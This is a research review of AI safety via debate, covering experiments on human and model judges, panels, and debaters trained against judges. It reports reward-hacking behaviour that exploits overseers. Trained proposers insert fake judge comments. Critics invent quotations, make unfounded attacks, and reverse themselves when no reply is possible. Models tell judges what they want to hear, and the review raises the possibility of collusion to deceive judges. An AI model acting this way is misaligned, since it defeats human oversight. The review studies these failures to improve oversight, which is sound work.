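GPT-4's checking lists were also poor. For the 12 questions it had answered wrongly, experts thought that only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. GPT-4 had no incentive to expose its own mistakes. A critic in a debate does have an incentive to expose mistakes, which is a reason to expect debate to do better here. Recchia and colleagues say that their results don't count against multi-round debate, which they didn't test. But they knew of no published experiment with human judges and a leading model as the consultant in which any oversight method had beaten open consultancy.

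### Jargon, padding and fallacies

If human judges have predictable weaknesses, a debater can exploit them. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, published October 2026) measured how much this helps the debater, in an experiment with preregistered hypotheses. For each of four detective stories with known culprits, two models argued before a judge who hadn't read the story. One model accused the culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect chosen because earlier readers had found them especially suspicious. Both had to keep to the facts of the story.

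The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit one of four biases:

- anchoring, the tendency to hold on to whatever information comes first;
- verbosity bias, the tendency to prefer longer arguments;
- the tendency to overlook fallacies, such as a false choice between two options;
- the tendency to find technical or legal jargon more credible.

The researchers rewrote the speeches accusing the culprit in some debates and those accusing the innocent suspect in others. This gave them 64 rewritten debates in addition to the 4 originals. Of the 400 people who took part, 369 passed the checks on attention and reading speed. Each participant judged one debate and earned a bonus if they named the culprit.

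Manipulating a side's speeches raised its chance of winning by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2 (p = 0.002). For example, a first speaker that would normally win 60% of the time would win about 69% if it manipulated its own speeches and about 51% if its opponent did so instead.

| Manipulation | Shift towards the manipulated side | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 points | 0.105 |
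| Fallacies | 7.1 points | 0.201 |
| Jargon | 7.2 points | 0.201 |
| Verbosity | 11.1 points | 0.052 |
| All four together | 8.6 points | 0.002 |

None of the four effects was statistically significant alone, and Liu and colleagues found no evidence that they differed in size. The experiment therefore supports the claim that such tricks work in general but doesn't show which ones do. It also probably overstates the effect of an average trick, because the researchers tested every manipulated debate on six model judges and kept it only if at least one changed its verdict towards the manipulated side and none changed the other way. But a debater in training would also discard tricks that failed, so this selection may be a fair imitation of judge hacking.

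A more serious limitation is that the opponent never replied to the tricks. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches and left the other side's unchanged, so nobody pointed out a fallacy, translated the jargon or complained that a long speech repeated itself, as an opponent trying to win might have done. The experiment shows that the tricks influence people when unanswered, but not whether a good reply would cancel their effect.

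Some judges resisted the tricks without help. The 88 who correctly identified the side that had used a trick chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. But the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, so some judges may have called a side biased because they had already decided against it.

Both sides could use the tricks, which led to more correct verdicts when used to argue that the culprit was guilty and fewer when used to argue that the innocent suspect was. The shift of 8.6 points is therefore neither a gain nor a loss in accuracy. Judges were right about half the time overall, roughly the rate expected from guessing. Nobody judged the cases without a debate, so the experiment can't show whether the debates helped judges, misled them or had no effect.

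### Arguing for what one believes, and speaking last

A debater assigned a wrong answer isn't lying if it believes that answer. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) therefore asked four models for their opinions before letting them debate. The researchers used 145 moral dilemmas and contested questions, and kept only those on which each model's usual answer stayed the same when they reworded the question. The models then argued each side, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge.

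All four models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge may have shared the debaters' opinions. It chose the same side in about 85% of the debates on a given question, whichever models were arguing. If it already leaned towards the view that most models hold, debaters defending that view would win more often even if sincerity didn't improve their arguments.

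Another result fits this explanation. The researchers had a different model, GPT-5, compare individual arguments without telling it which ones the debaters believed. It tended to rate arguments that went against a debater's own beliefs as clearer, more relevant and better supported. So the models seem able to argue well for positions they reject, and they may have persuaded the judge less because those positions were unpopular. The questions had no correct answers, so the experiment measures only persuasion.

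When researchers let the models choose a side and told them that the judge disagreed with them, the models often gave up their own opinion and defended the judge's. They seldom switched sides when they knew nothing about the judge. A debater free to choose its answer, as in open debate, might therefore choose the one it expects the judge to like, even without training on the judge's verdicts.

Carro and colleagues also compared simultaneous debates with debates in which the models took turns. In five of the six pairings of models, the model that spoke second won significantly more often than chance. Thibaut and Walker had similarly found in their courtroom experiments that the side that presented last had more influence on the verdict.

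Liu and colleagues found the opposite with human judges, who were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the true culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. But that side spoke first in every debate about two of the four stories and second in every debate about the other two. The true culprit may have been easier to identify in the stories where that side spoke first. Running debates on each story in both orders would separate the effect of speaking order from differences between the stories.

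## Should several judges vote separately or deliberate?

Most debate experiments use one judge for each verdict. In October 2026, Carro and colleagues published a study that also tested groups. It recorded judges' answers before a debate, after it and, for some, after a discussion with other judges. Human judges became more accurate after reading a debate, but discussing it afterwards made them more confident without making them more accurate. Groups whose members voted separately had the highest scores, although the study did not compare voting and deliberation on equal terms. For panels of model judges, results depended largely on whether the members made the same mistakes, and studies of model panels without debaters suggest that they usually do.

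### Ten unfamiliar topics

The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror molecules, exascale computers and images of black holes. Each topic had a true and a false general claim, and ten narrower questions, each with a true and a false answer. For supersonic aircraft, the false general claim was that nobody has built one that flies reliably. One narrower question was about American policy in the 1970s. The true answer was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights and so constrained an existing market. The false answer was that the United States funded exploratory research and then gave up.

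The 507 participants first chose between the two general claims, and the researchers kept the numbers who chose correctly and incorrectly roughly equal. Each participant then answered one narrower question and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Most then read three rounds of debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, each assigned one answer and limited to 100 words a round. In the supersonic debate, one side cited the Concorde's commercial service from 1976, and the other replied that a government can't ban something that doesn't work yet. Software had checked quotations in the short-story experiments, but it didn't check claims in these debates. Afterwards the participants answered again. Each judged only one debate, so nobody could apply lessons from an earlier one.

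A consultancy group instead questioned a single copy of the model, which had been assigned an answer. Another group read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic, such as whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight.

### Results for single judges

| | Judges | Right before | Right after | Errors corrected | Right answers overturned | Average confidence |
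|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 of 54 | 4 of 38 | 58 → 68 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 of 39 | 18 of 41 | 57 → 73 |
| Debate, then a different question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | – | – | 53 → 57 |

The counts of changed answers were calculated from the published percentages. Only the gain in the top row is statistically significant (p = 0.028). Consultancy raised confidence the most, by 16 points, without improving accuracy.

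Debate and consultancy corrected similar numbers of errors, but consultancy overturned far more right answers. Rahman and colleagues had found the same pattern with claims about COVID-19.

Judges in the debate group corrected 35% of their errors and overturned only 11% of their right answers. Random changes of mind would also have raised the group's score, because it started below 50%, but they would have overturned right and wrong answers at the same rate. The debates therefore did more than make judges change their minds at random. The final score was still modest, at 53 right answers out of 92, and 92 people guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time. Judges who began with the false general belief improved from 20% to 44%, so most of them were still wrong.

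Among the judges Carro and colleagues examined, those who were at least 75% confident after the debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for the whole pool. This is a reason to give confident votes more weight.

It is premature to conclude that the benefit of a debate carries over to related questions. The researchers think it does because the judges who answered a different question were about as accurate as those who answered the original one. But the true difference between the groups could plausibly be 13 to 15 points in either direction, and 58.4% accuracy is not significantly better than guessing.

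Models judged the same debates with mixed results.

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss are statistically significant. The stronger models already knew most of the facts, and the researchers acknowledge that the gap in ability between these models and the debaters was narrow. Two of the small models, Gemma and Llama, mostly chose the side they read first. Gemma was right 68% of the time when the correct case came first in the transcript and 27% of the time when it came second. For Llama, the figures were 83% and 42%.

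### Talking after the debate

In the deliberation experiment, 127 people read a debate, answered alone and then joined a chat room with a few others who had read the same debate. A researcher posted neutral prompts to keep everyone involved and closed the room after 3 to 10 minutes. Then everyone answered again.

| | Before debate | After debate | After deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
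| Average confidence | 56 | 66 | 71 |

During the discussions, 6 people corrected an error and 7 abandoned a right answer, yet confidence rose by another 5 points. This is the clearest case in the study of argument making people more confident in their verdicts without making the verdicts more accurate, even though everyone wanted the right answer.

The judges may have had little to tell one another, because everyone in a room had read the same 600 words or so about a subject that few of them knew. In the Buenos Aires groups that benefited from talking, people had brought different pieces of general knowledge.

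In another experiment, 105 people each discussed the debate with two models, one arguing for each answer, without knowing that they were talking to models. Their accuracy rose from 50.5% before the debate to 54.3% after it and 57.1% after the discussion, while their confidence rose from 63 to 76. None of the changes in accuracy was significant.

### What the votes added

After the experiments with debates, Carro and colleagues sorted 216 participants into 72 groups of three, placing people who had read the same debate together. They used the participants' answers to work out what each group would have decided, so no actual vote took place.

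| | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

With weighted votes, one judge who is 90% confident can outvote two who are each 40% confident. Both gains are significant (p = 0.028).

Both the 45.8% and the 65.3% come from votes, so the rise between them shows how much the debate improved the groups' verdicts, not how much voting helped. Of the 216 individual voters, 43 corrected an error and 15 overturned a right answer, a net gain of 13 points. Counting the votes in groups of three raised the gain to 19 points.

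Comparing a group with its typical member shows how much voting itself contributes. Across the three experiments that supplied the voters, 58.6% of 324 judges were right after the debate. By the jury theorem, a majority of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right 62.8% of the time, close to the 62.5% observed. The comparison is rough because the voters were only part of that sample, but it suggests that voting raised accuracy by about 4 points.

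Weighting the votes made even less difference. It produced two more correct verdicts out of 72 than a simple majority did, the same gap as before anyone had read a debate.

The figures also can't show that voting beats deliberation, because the 65.3% is the accuracy of group verdicts and the 62.2% is the accuracy of individual answers after deliberation. Those same individuals were right 63.0% of the time before they talked. A fair test would count the votes in each chat room before and after the discussion. Since only 13 of the 127 people changed their answers, the two counts would probably have been close.

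### Panels of models with planted beliefs

The researchers wanted some model judges to start out wrong, so they wrote a belief into each judge's instructions, true for some judges and false for others. They also told the judges to revise the belief if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. The researchers acknowledge that a model might interpret these instructions as contradictory, so a judge that kept a false belief may only have been following its instructions.

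Panels of three had two judges with one belief and one with the other, and panels of seven were split four to three. The majority had the true belief in about half of the panels, so panels of either size would have scored about 50% if every judge had followed its planted belief.

Most panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4. The diverse panels drew on five models, and each judge also had a random persona with attributes such as religion and political affiliation.

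| Panel | Before debate | After debate | After deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies, majority vote | 50.5% | 53.8% | – |
| Seven copies, majority vote | 52.5% | 56.3% | – |
| Three copies, weighted vote | 52.5% | 55.3% | – |
| Seven copies, weighted vote | 63.1% | 62.1% | – |
| Three copies, deliberation | 51.1% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| Seven copies, deliberation | 50.5% | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| Three copies, forced to agree | 50.8% | 49.0% | 44.0% |
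| Three diverse judges, deliberation | 59.9% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Seven diverse judges, deliberation | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% |

The rows for votes and forced agreement show how accurate the panels' verdicts were, and the other rows show how accurate individual judges were. Larger panels were not significantly more accurate than smaller ones under any procedure.

Forcing judges to agree lowered accuracy by 4.9 points (p = 0.022). But Carro and colleagues counted a panel as wrong if it never reached agreement. This happened in 4.1% of panels and could account for most of the drop. Accuracy may have fallen more because panels with a correct majority reached no verdict than because judges persuaded one another of falsehoods.

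Judges in the minority tended to give way to the majority. In panels of three copies that were free to disagree, minority judges changed their answers 25% of the time, compared with 8% for majority judges. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 54% and 5%. Without forced agreement, minority judges abandoned right answers in 26% of cases and wrong answers in 18%. That difference is not statistically significant, but it gives no sign that judges were more likely to keep an answer when it was right.

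Conformity of this kind can't improve a panel's vote. If two of three judges are right and the third gives in, the judges' average accuracy rises from 67% to 100%. If two of three are wrong and the third gives in, it falls from 33% to zero. The majority verdict stays the same in both cases, but the panel loses a dissenting vote that might have prompted someone to look again.

The best evidence for deliberation comes from diverse panels of seven, whose judges became 6 points more accurate while talking (p = 0.006). Minority judges in these panels gave up wrong answers 28% of the time and right ones only 11%, so they don't seem to have changed their answers only because they were outnumbered.

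One reason for caution is that models and personas varied together, so nobody can tell which made the difference. The diverse judges also resisted the planted falsehoods more often, and more of them were right from the start. Half of the improvement only recovered accuracy lost during the debate, so the judges finished 3 points above where they began. Most importantly, the researchers did not test a vote by diverse judges. If seven judges are each right 58.3% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 68% of the time. A vote by real models would be less accurate than that, but it might still match or exceed the 64.3% that deliberation achieved.

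In all these experiments, the debaters argued for fixed answers that the researchers had written themselves and that no experts had checked. The study therefore shows how panels handle ordinary disputes, but it is much weaker evidence of how well they would resist judge hacking.

### How often model judges make the same mistakes

Several researchers have measured how far judges from different developers err together. In these experiments, no debaters argue before the judges.

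Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tried a strict panel that accepts an answer only if three judges, built on Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, all accept it. The answers came from a small Qwen model that Zhou had trained on its own verdicts about school mathematics problems, and which had learned to write convincing wrong answers. Individually, the judges accepted 90.6%, 56.8% and 91.8% of the wrong answers. If their errors had been independent, all three would have accepted

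0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918 = 47%

of them. The panel accepted 55%, and an average of 65% over three training runs.

Shared errors therefore explain only part of this failure. Even if the judges' errors had been independent, the panel would have passed nearly half of the wrong answers, because two of the three judges accepted almost everything. The panel was hardly stricter than the Llama judge alone. Shared errors had mattered more before the training, when the panel passed 44% of the wrong answers, compared with the 24% expected from independent errors. In a separate test, three judges unanimously accepted 16% of faulty computer programs, 2.4 times the rate expected from independent errors. The judges voted separately in all of these tests, which did not protect the panels against weaknesses that all their judges shared.

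Changing how each judge worked helped far more than adding judges. When Zhou told the Qwen judge to recompute the answer before scoring, it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted 1.2%. This judge could solve 93% of the problems alone. A weaker judge that usually couldn't write the programs it was assessing did slightly worse under the same rule. Writing down an answer first is therefore a good defence for a judge that could do the task alone, but debate is meant for judges that can't.

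*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small models on the easier task of deciding whether a solution was correct when they could see the reference answer. The best judge was right 89.55% of the time. The ten possible juries of three drawn from the top five judges scored between 88.82% and 89.61%, so the best jury beat the best single judge by 0.06 points. If three judges were each right 89% of the time and made their errors independently, their majority vote would be right 97% of the time.

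The judges shared most of their errors, although some of those may not have been errors. An automatic marker decided which solutions were correct, and the researchers acknowledge that it can misread unusual formatting. Whenever it did, every judge who was right would have counted as wrong.

Discussion made these judges less accurate in every setup. Three judges gave separate verdicts and then criticised one another's reasoning for up to five rounds. The best panel of identical models scored 0.8 points below the same model working alone, and the best panel of different models scored 3.3 points below its strongest member. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" gives judges little to exchange, so a confident mistake spreads more easily than a correction. All three judges had the question, the solution and the reference answer, so none could contribute a fact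 the others lacked. Mixing different models helped the diverse panels of seven but not these panels, perhaps because weaker members could make a strong one less accurate.

Even judges with very different designs can fail on the same cases. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared language models with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities and writes no reasoning. The judges rated essays, chatbot replies and other texts that people had already scored against the same criteria. On 84 of Jev's most confident errors, three language models from different developers repeated its wrong rating 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. With a different classifier in place of Jev, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Pooling the judges' verdicts was not reliably more accurate than using the most accurate judge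 alone.

Picking the most confident errors probably exaggerates the overlap, because those cases look clear to any judge. Over all of Jev's errors, the overlap was 19 to 34 points higher than if the judges had erred independently, in six of the seven collections with graded ratings. An "error" here is a disagreement with human raters, and where an item had several raters, they were split on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. Some of the overlap may therefore come from the judges sharing a reading of the criteria that people dispute. The judges in this study did not discuss their ratings, so it offers no evidence on whether discussion would have exposed the shared mistakes.

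### Discussion among models without debaters

In the remaining studies, models answer questions together, with no opposing sides to judge. These studies show what discussion adds beyond counting the models' separate answers.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, had five copies of a small model answer questions from seven collections, then either counted the answers immediately or let the copies discuss and revise them first. The table gives average accuracy for two models.

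| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy alone | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

For Qwen, the advantage of voting at once came entirely from simple arithmetic, where voting at once scored 99% and voting after two rounds scored 76%. On the other six collections, the two procedures scored about the same. For Llama, voting at once still led by 2.5 points when arithmetic was excluded.

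The results also show that a vote can remove errors the copies don't share. Voting raised Qwen's score in arithmetic from 81% to 99%, because the copies made different mistakes and the majority could outvote each one. It raised the score in professional medicine by less than a point, because copies of a model lack the same knowledge and a vote can't supply it.

Choi and colleagues explain the lack of benefit from discussion with a simple model of belief. Imagine that an agent keeps a tally with 6 marks for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one, and so believes the right answer with 60% confidence. It hears from one peer with the same beliefs and adds a mark for whatever the peer says. The peer is right 60% of the time, which moves the agent to 7/11, or 63.6%. Otherwise the agent drops to 6/11, or 54.5%. On average its belief becomes

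0.6 × 63.6% + 0.4 × 54.5% = 60%,

exactly where it started. Mathematicians call a process like this a martingale. Individual agents drift towards right or wrong answers, but the group's average belief in the right answer is not expected to improve.

The theorem assumes that agents give every answer the same weight, however good the reasons behind it. If agents can recognise a sound argument, right answers will influence them more than wrong ones, and discussion will help. Accuracy did improve when the researchers changed the procedure to give correct answers more influence. The dispute is therefore about whether real judges do better than simply counting how many agents gave each answer.

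*DeliberationBench* (Kaushal and Singh, 2026) reports a much larger gap, but it is poor evidence against deliberation. Five small models each drafted answers to 270 questions. In the baseline, GPT-4o picked the best draft, and this won 82.5% of the time, against 13.8% for the best of three "deliberation" procedures. GPT-4o also graded the final comparisons, so it was often judging an answer it had already chosen. The researchers reported win rates, although they had reference answers and could have measured accuracy. In two of the procedures, a weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, did the ranking or scoring by itself. Only the third involved an exchange, in which five advocates defended the drafts before GPT-4o. None of the procedures had a panel of judges who talked to one another. The researchers also did not measure whether the judges shared errors or whether the advocates contributed anything that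 the drafts lacked.

*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared voting and consensus as ways to end a discussion between three copies of a small Llama model, each playing a different expert. Voting scored 13.2 points higher on reasoning tasks, and consensus scored 2.8 points higher on tests of knowledge. But the copies voted only after three rounds of discussion, so their votes were not independent. Consensus groups stopped after 1.4 rounds on average. Voting's advantage on reasoning also came from only two of the three question sets, and the two procedures scored equally on the third. On one of those two sets, a collection of murder mysteries, voting groups scored 55%, while consensus groups scored 28%, about the same as a single copy.

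The researchers did not measure shared errors, though copies of one model are likely to have many. On one set of reasoning questions, accuracy tended to fall slightly as the copies discussed for more rounds before voting. In other tests, Kaesberg and colleagues improved results by up to 3.3% by having every copy draft its own solution before seeing the others. Limiting what the copies could say to one another while they refined a shared answer improved results by up to 7.4%. Both changes kept the answers more varied.

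## What happens when debaters are trained to win?

Most debaters in experiments so far were not trained on a judge's verdicts. Researchers gave a model instructions, or chose the most convincing of several arguments it had written, which is how Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts. Training changes the model itself over thousands of debates, and can produce arguments that the original model would almost never have written. Kenton and colleagues found in 2026 that training against a critic made a model better at mathematics than training without one, and that the judge stayed about as good at telling right solutions from wrong ones. But they had to limit the critic to 150 words, because critics without a limit learned to win by writing at length.

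### Three measures that can move apart

Training can change how often the proposer's solutions are right, how often the judge approves them, and how often the verdicts are correct. In this invented example, a proposer attempts 100 problems before training and again after each of two different training runs.

| | Before training | Proposer learns to fool the judge | Critic learns to fool the judge |
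|---|---|---|---|
| Right solutions | 60 | 55 | 75 |
| Right solutions approved | 48 of 60 | 54 of 55 | 30 of 75 |
| Wrong solutions approved | 12 of 40 | 36 of 45 | 2 of 25 |
| Proposer's win rate | 60% | 90% | 32% |
| Verdict accuracy | 76% | 63% | 53% |

Verdicts become less accurate in both training runs. When the proposer learns to fool the judge, it wins more debates but its solutions get worse. When the critic learns to fool the judge, the proposer loses two thirds of its debates even though it solves more problems.

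The proposer can improve while losing because training favours whichever solutions score higher than its other attempts. With the deceptive critic, a right solution wins 40% of the time and a wrong one 8%, so training still favours right solutions. With the deceptive proposer, the figures are 98% and 80%, so a convincing wrong solution is rewarded nearly as much as a right one and may be much easier to write. Arcadia Alignment also argues that the proposer can improve without the judge becoming more accurate, as long as the judge's verdicts favour right solutions on average.

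A developer with no answer key sees only the proposer's win rate. A rise from 60% to 90% could mean that the proposer is solving more problems or that it has learned to mislead the judge.

### Training debaters to defend assigned answers

A 2023 attempt to train debaters did not make judges significantly more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported the first success a year later, using questions about short stories that the judge couldn't read. The debaters were copies of a small Llama model that had first learned to imitate transcripts of human and GPT-4 debaters.

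At each turn, the model wrote two speeches for the same side. The researchers continued the debate from each one and scored the speech by the judge's average confidence in that side at the end. They then trained the model to prefer the first speech with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−7 × (score 1 − score 2))).

The model learned to prefer the higher-scoring speech about 80% of the time when the two speeches scored 0.70 and 0.50, but only 52% of the time when they scored 0.51 and 0.50, so tiny differences in score had little effect.

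During training, the debaters' win rate against other versions of the model rose from 31% to 67%. Verdict accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, a small gain but very unlikely to be due to chance. Consultants trained the same way also became more convincing, with their win rate rising from 36% to about 50%, but their judges became no more accurate.

The trained debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as they had before training, while the consultants seemed to quote less. In the trained consultants' second speeches, 98% of the quoted material repeated quotes from their first. Debaters that did well with the training judge also did well with GPT-4o, a judge they hadn't trained with. The correlation between win rates with the two judges was 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants. The consultants had apparently learned more tricks that worked only on the training judge.

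This is good evidence that competition can make training more honest when the judge lacks information. But the researchers assigned each debater its answer, so the experiment couldn't show whether training made the model's own answers more accurate.

### Critics that attacked every solution

In a 2026 experiment on competition mathematics, researchers trained one Qwen model as both proposer and critic. The proposer wrote its own solutions, and a much smaller Llama model judged. The proposer's solutions became more accurate. With this judge, they improved more than in training without a critic, but less than when the researchers rewarded the model for matching the true answers.

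The judge's verdicts became less accurate as training went on. In debates where the critic spoke twice, accuracy fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong language. It had also learned to agree with the proposer in its first speech and reverse itself in the second, when the proposer could no longer reply.

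The researchers also tried the Qwen model as its own judge. It was almost perfect at recognising wrong solutions at the start, and the proposer improved about as much with a critic as without one. The critic still learned to make harsh, unfounded attacks, but more slowly.

These results resemble the hypothetical case of the deceptive critic, where the proposer keeps improving because correct solutions still do better than wrong ones. They are preliminary because they come from a single random seed and because the researchers put more work into the instructions for debate than into those for the version without a critic.

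### The Google DeepMind experiment

Kenton and colleagues used more capable models and problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. One Gemini 2.5 Flash model learned both roles, while the judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed the same throughout. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself, slightly more than the proposer could at the start of training, but the proposer soon overtook it.

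The proposer wrote a solution and the critic attacked it. The judge then voted on whether the final answer was right, and each side's reward was the share of votes in its favor. Both could reason privately before writing. These rewards did not depend on the true answers. For comparison, the researchers also trained the model with the judge but no critic, and separately with rewards based on the true answers.

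Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the proposer's accuracy peaked and then fell. With a critic, accuracy rose more slowly but reached a higher peak and stayed near it.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

True answers raised the peak by 4.67 points compared with training without a critic, and debate raised it by 2.11 points. Debate therefore recovered

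(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 45%

of the gap. This percentage is much less precise than it looks. If the peak with a critic were one point lower, debate would have recovered 24% of the gap, and if it were one point higher, 67%. Each of the three peaks is uncertain by roughly a point, and the one for true answers comes from a single training run. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak really is higher, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

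Accuracy after the peak matters more in practice, because someone training on problems without known answers can't tell when it starts to fall and could easily train a model without a critic for too long. With a critic, the timing of when to stop would matter much less.

### Was the judge really harder to fool?

Kenton and colleagues measured the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have no connection with the truth. Let a be the number of right solutions approved, b the wrong ones rejected, c the wrong ones approved and d the right ones rejected. Then

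MCC = (a × b − c × d) / √((a + c)(a + d)(b + c)(b + d)).

In the invented example, the judge scores 0.50 before training and 0.30 after either run. The measure therefore detects judge hacking by either the proposer or the critic, whereas the proposer's win rate rises in one run and falls in the other. In the actual experiment, the judge's MCC fell steadily without a critic but stayed stable for much longer with one.

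The transcripts show that without a critic, the proposer learned to insert fake comments from the judge or an opponent. These appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. The proposer also wrote in an authoritative tone and declared problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the proposer did not insert fake comments late in training, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed.

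Some of the stability may have come from slower training. To keep the two players balanced, the researchers made each update about a quarter as large, and only about half of the training examples taught the proposer to write solutions. A proposer that learns more slowly has less chance to learn to fool the judge. The three runs without a critic differed only in their random seeds, so the comparison can't separate the effect of criticism from that of slower learning.

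However, the proposer probably didn't just run out of training time. The researchers tested versions of each player against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent, and found that the critic seemed to stop improving after about a quarter of training and the proposer after about 40%.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

In early runs without a word limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every debate. The proposer's accuracy then collapsed, whereas in the Qwen experiment it continued to improve. If a judge rejects nearly everything, right and wrong solutions earn almost the same reward, so the proposer has little to learn from.

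The team limited the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced its reward when it went over. All three limits worked about equally well. At 150 words, the critic used more bold text and emphatic language and could occasionally dominate, but the proposer's accuracy did not drop. Kenton and colleagues think the critic has a built-in advantage because it can adapt its attack to a solution it has already seen, while the proposer has to prepare for any attack.

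A word limit may also stop the critic from explaining a subtle mistake. In the trained debates, the critic often pointed out steps that the proposer had skipped, but it also raised trivial doubts about the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real. It conceded frequently early in training but rarely by the end, even when it was instructed to confirm correct solutions, because the reward for winning had overridden the instructions.

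Another test suggests that the critic could detect more errors than it could persuade the judge to accept. The researchers rewarded one critic for correctly saying whether a solution was right, and it learned to do this reasonably well. Another critic, rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict, improved only slowly. The judge may have been too hard to sway, or its verdicts too erratic to learn from. Either way, the result counts against the hope that a model that can identify the right answer will easily convince a weaker judge of it.

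Three differences could explain why the judge held up here but not in the Qwen experiment. The Qwen critic could write up to 768 tokens per turn, several times the DeepMind limit, and the Llama judge was probably less able than DeepMind's. The DeepMind experiment gives both explanations some direct support, because its judge also failed when critiques were long and did worse when the researchers weakened it. Kenton and colleagues also suggest that the Qwen model had less to learn, since it could already solve most of its problems at the start. They think this is why the researchers limited how long it could reason. In the DeepMind experiment, both the proposer and the critic had more room to improve.

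### A weaker judge and a right of reply

Kenton and colleagues then weakened their judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written assessment to fewer than 50 words. It could no longer solve most problems itself and had to rely on what the debaters told it. The proposer fooled this judge much faster when there was no critic. Adding a critic made the judge more accurate and the proposer's solutions better, and letting the proposer reply to the critic improved both further. With a reply, the proposer was nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and a single critique.

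The reply didn't help the normal judge, which agrees with earlier experiments in which one critique did as well as a full debate. The extra round seems to matter when the judge can't check a critique without help. Facing the weakened judge, the critic learned to invent quotations from the solution and falsely accuse the proposer of misreading the problem, and the judge often accepted these claims. Once the proposer could reply, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics.

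The proposer argued poorly, replying in capital letters and accusing the critic of various failings. But a developer who intends to keep only the proposer's initial solutions can tolerate this if those solutions improve.

The researchers also instructed some proposers to give wrong answers and some critics to lead the judge to the wrong verdict. Training still brought the proposers to about the same peak accuracy as before, because solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. When both players had these instructions and the judge was weak, the critic kept inventing errors and the judge became less accurate, but the proposer's solutions still improved.

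This test is mild because a model that stops following an instruction may not as easily give up a goal it has learned. Kenton and colleagues add that debate gives reliable verdicts only if both models are trying to win, because two models that were already misaligned might cooperate to deceive the judge. The researchers therefore hope to start debate training before a model has any inclination to do so.

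Mathematics was also an awkward test in one respect, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, not whether the reasoning was sound. If the critic exposed a faulty step, the answer might still be correct, and the judge could find out only by solving the problem, which is work that debate is supposed to spare it. But mathematical answers are definite, and Kenton and colleagues expect plausible falsehoods to be harder to detect in tasks that depend on opinion or values.

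### Does the critic have to learn too?

Arcadia Alignment separated the benefit of having a critic from the benefit of making the critic better at winning. It used best-of-N selection, which takes less compute than training and can strengthen each player independently.

The main experiment used 28 questions on programming, grid puzzles, and proofs in Lean, a language in which software can check proofs. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution, and 20 replies to each critique, at a cost of about $500. A weaker Qwen model read a solution, either alone or with the arguments about it, and estimated the probability that the solution was correct.

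A proposer that draws n solutions at random and keeps the one with the highest score will choose the solution ranked k-th from the bottom with probability

(k / 50)ⁿ − ((k − 1) / 50)ⁿ.

When n is 10, it chooses the judge's favourite 18% of the time, compared with 2% when it picks at random. The critic selects in the same way, but picks the critique that most lowers the judge's score. A solution must keep a high score after the most damaging critiques to succeed against a strong critic.

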